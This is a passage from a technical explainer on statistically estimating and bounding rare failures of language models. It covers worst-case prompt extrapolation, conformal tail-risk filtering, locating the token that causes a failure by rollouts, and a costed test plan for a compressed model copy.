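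s(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The paper prints this last formula with the wrong sign for b.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability p of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.001. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. A straight line implies that it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 5.18 at 10,000 and 3.89 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should therefore fail about 2 percent of the time.

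Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous instructions. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and 34 percent were too low. To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of the probability of any harmful answer.

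The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. The method also can't anticipate a failure whose cause is separate from those of the failures it extrapolates from. If a copy fails only on an obscure programming library that comes up once in 100,000 prompts, the ten riskiest of 1,000 prompts will probably contain no sign of it.

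### Filtering outputs to limit the tail average

A developer can also filter a model's outputs until the tail average, the mean of the worst few percent of losses, is low enough. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, draw several answers to each prompt, score them automatically and remove those that score above a cut-off. If no answer is left, the system declines to reply. To set the cut-off, people rate the answers to n calibration prompts, and the worst rating among the remaining answers is the loss for that prompt. The method picks the highest cut-off at which

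estimated tail average + zσ/√n ≤ α

as long as every lower cut-off also satisfies this condition. Here α is the highest acceptable tail average, σ/√n is the standard error of the estimate, and z is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence. The guarantee holds even if the automatic scores agree poorly with people's ratings, although the filter may then have to remove many good answers.

The calibration prompts must be independent and come from the same source as the prompts in use. The paper's introduction describes the guarantees as finite-sample, but the main theorem holds only as n grows without limit. The theorem also assumes that losses vary continuously, which excludes losses scored only as pass or fail.

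If failures are so rare that 1,000 calibration prompts produce none, the estimated tail average and σ are both zero, so the condition holds for any α. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the average of the worst 1 percent could then be as high as 0.3. One of the paper's more cautious alternatives is valid at any sample size, but with 1,000 prompts it has to assume the worst possible rating for the entire worst 1 percent.

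### From a failed output to a token

Apart from the sum over known bad tokens, these methods mainly estimate how often whole outputs fail. To find the token responsible for a failure, a tester needs a failed output and rollouts from positions within it to estimate the probability of failure at each position. The tested model should generate these rollouts, even if an altered model produced the failed output.

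The failure probability before the bad token may be too small to measure, but the tester only has to show that it is low. If none of 64 rollouts from just before the token fail, the probability is at most about 4.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If 60 of 64 rollouts from just after the token fail, the token is clearly decisive. The tester can find such a jump in a 10,000-token output in about 14 steps by repeatedly halving the search range, as the Phi-4 team did. If the probability climbs gradually, no single token is responsible.

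Inserting a suspect token also makes it possible to estimate a rare failure without waiting for it to happen:

P(failure through the token) = P(token) × P(failure after the token)

Suppose a copy assigns a probability of 0.001 to a wrong digit, and 60 of the 64 rollouts it continues from that digit fail. The digit then causes about 0.094 percent of the outputs that reach that position to fail. Direct sampling from that position would need about 3,200 outputs for a 95 percent chance of producing at least one such failure.

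### A test plan for a compressed copy

The following plan checks whether a copy fails on more than 1 percent of 10,000-token outputs, and looks for the tokens responsible.

1. Draw 300 prompts at random from real use. Generate one output per prompt with the original and one with the copy, using the settings that users will have, and check every output for failures.
2. Score all 600 outputs with both models. For each output, record the largest divergence, its position and the number of tokens above several thresholds. Measure the divergence in both directions, since one direction can miss tokens that only the copy would write. Also add up the copy's probabilities for any known bad tokens.
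3. Choose 50 suspect positions, starting with the largest divergences in the copy's failed outputs. At each position, insert the original's top choice and, separately, the token whose probability the copy raised most. Let the original generate 16 rollouts from each.
4. At the ten positions where the copy's token lowers the success rate most, generate 128 new rollouts from each of the two tokens. The first 16 will tend to exaggerate the largest drops.

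The table gives the cost if the rollouts average 5,000 tokens.

| Step | Tokens generated | Tokens scored |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outputs from both models | 6 million | 0 |
| 2. Divergences | 0 | 12 million |
| 3. First rollouts | 8 million | 0 |
| 4. New rollouts | 12.8 million | 0 |
| Total | 26.8 million | 12 million |

At 2,000 tokens per second, generation takes a little under four hours, and scoring takes less time. Running 64 rollouts from every position of a single 10,000-token output would generate 3.2 billion tokens and take more than 18 days at the same speed.

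The 1 percent limit requires 300 outputs without a failure, so it only suits failures that the original model almost never has, such as corrupted names or malformed code. If both models fail on about 20 percent of prompts, a test with 300 prompts can reliably detect only differences of more than about six percentage points. The first rollouts can also miss moderate drops in success rate, because with 16 rollouts each, the difference between two success rates near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.18.

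The rule of three also applies to divergences. If none of the original's 300 outputs has a divergence above 1 nat, at most about 1 percent of such outputs have one. Lowering either limit to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 outputs, or 30 million tokens from the model that writes them. A limit of one in a million would take about 174 days of generation at the same speed.
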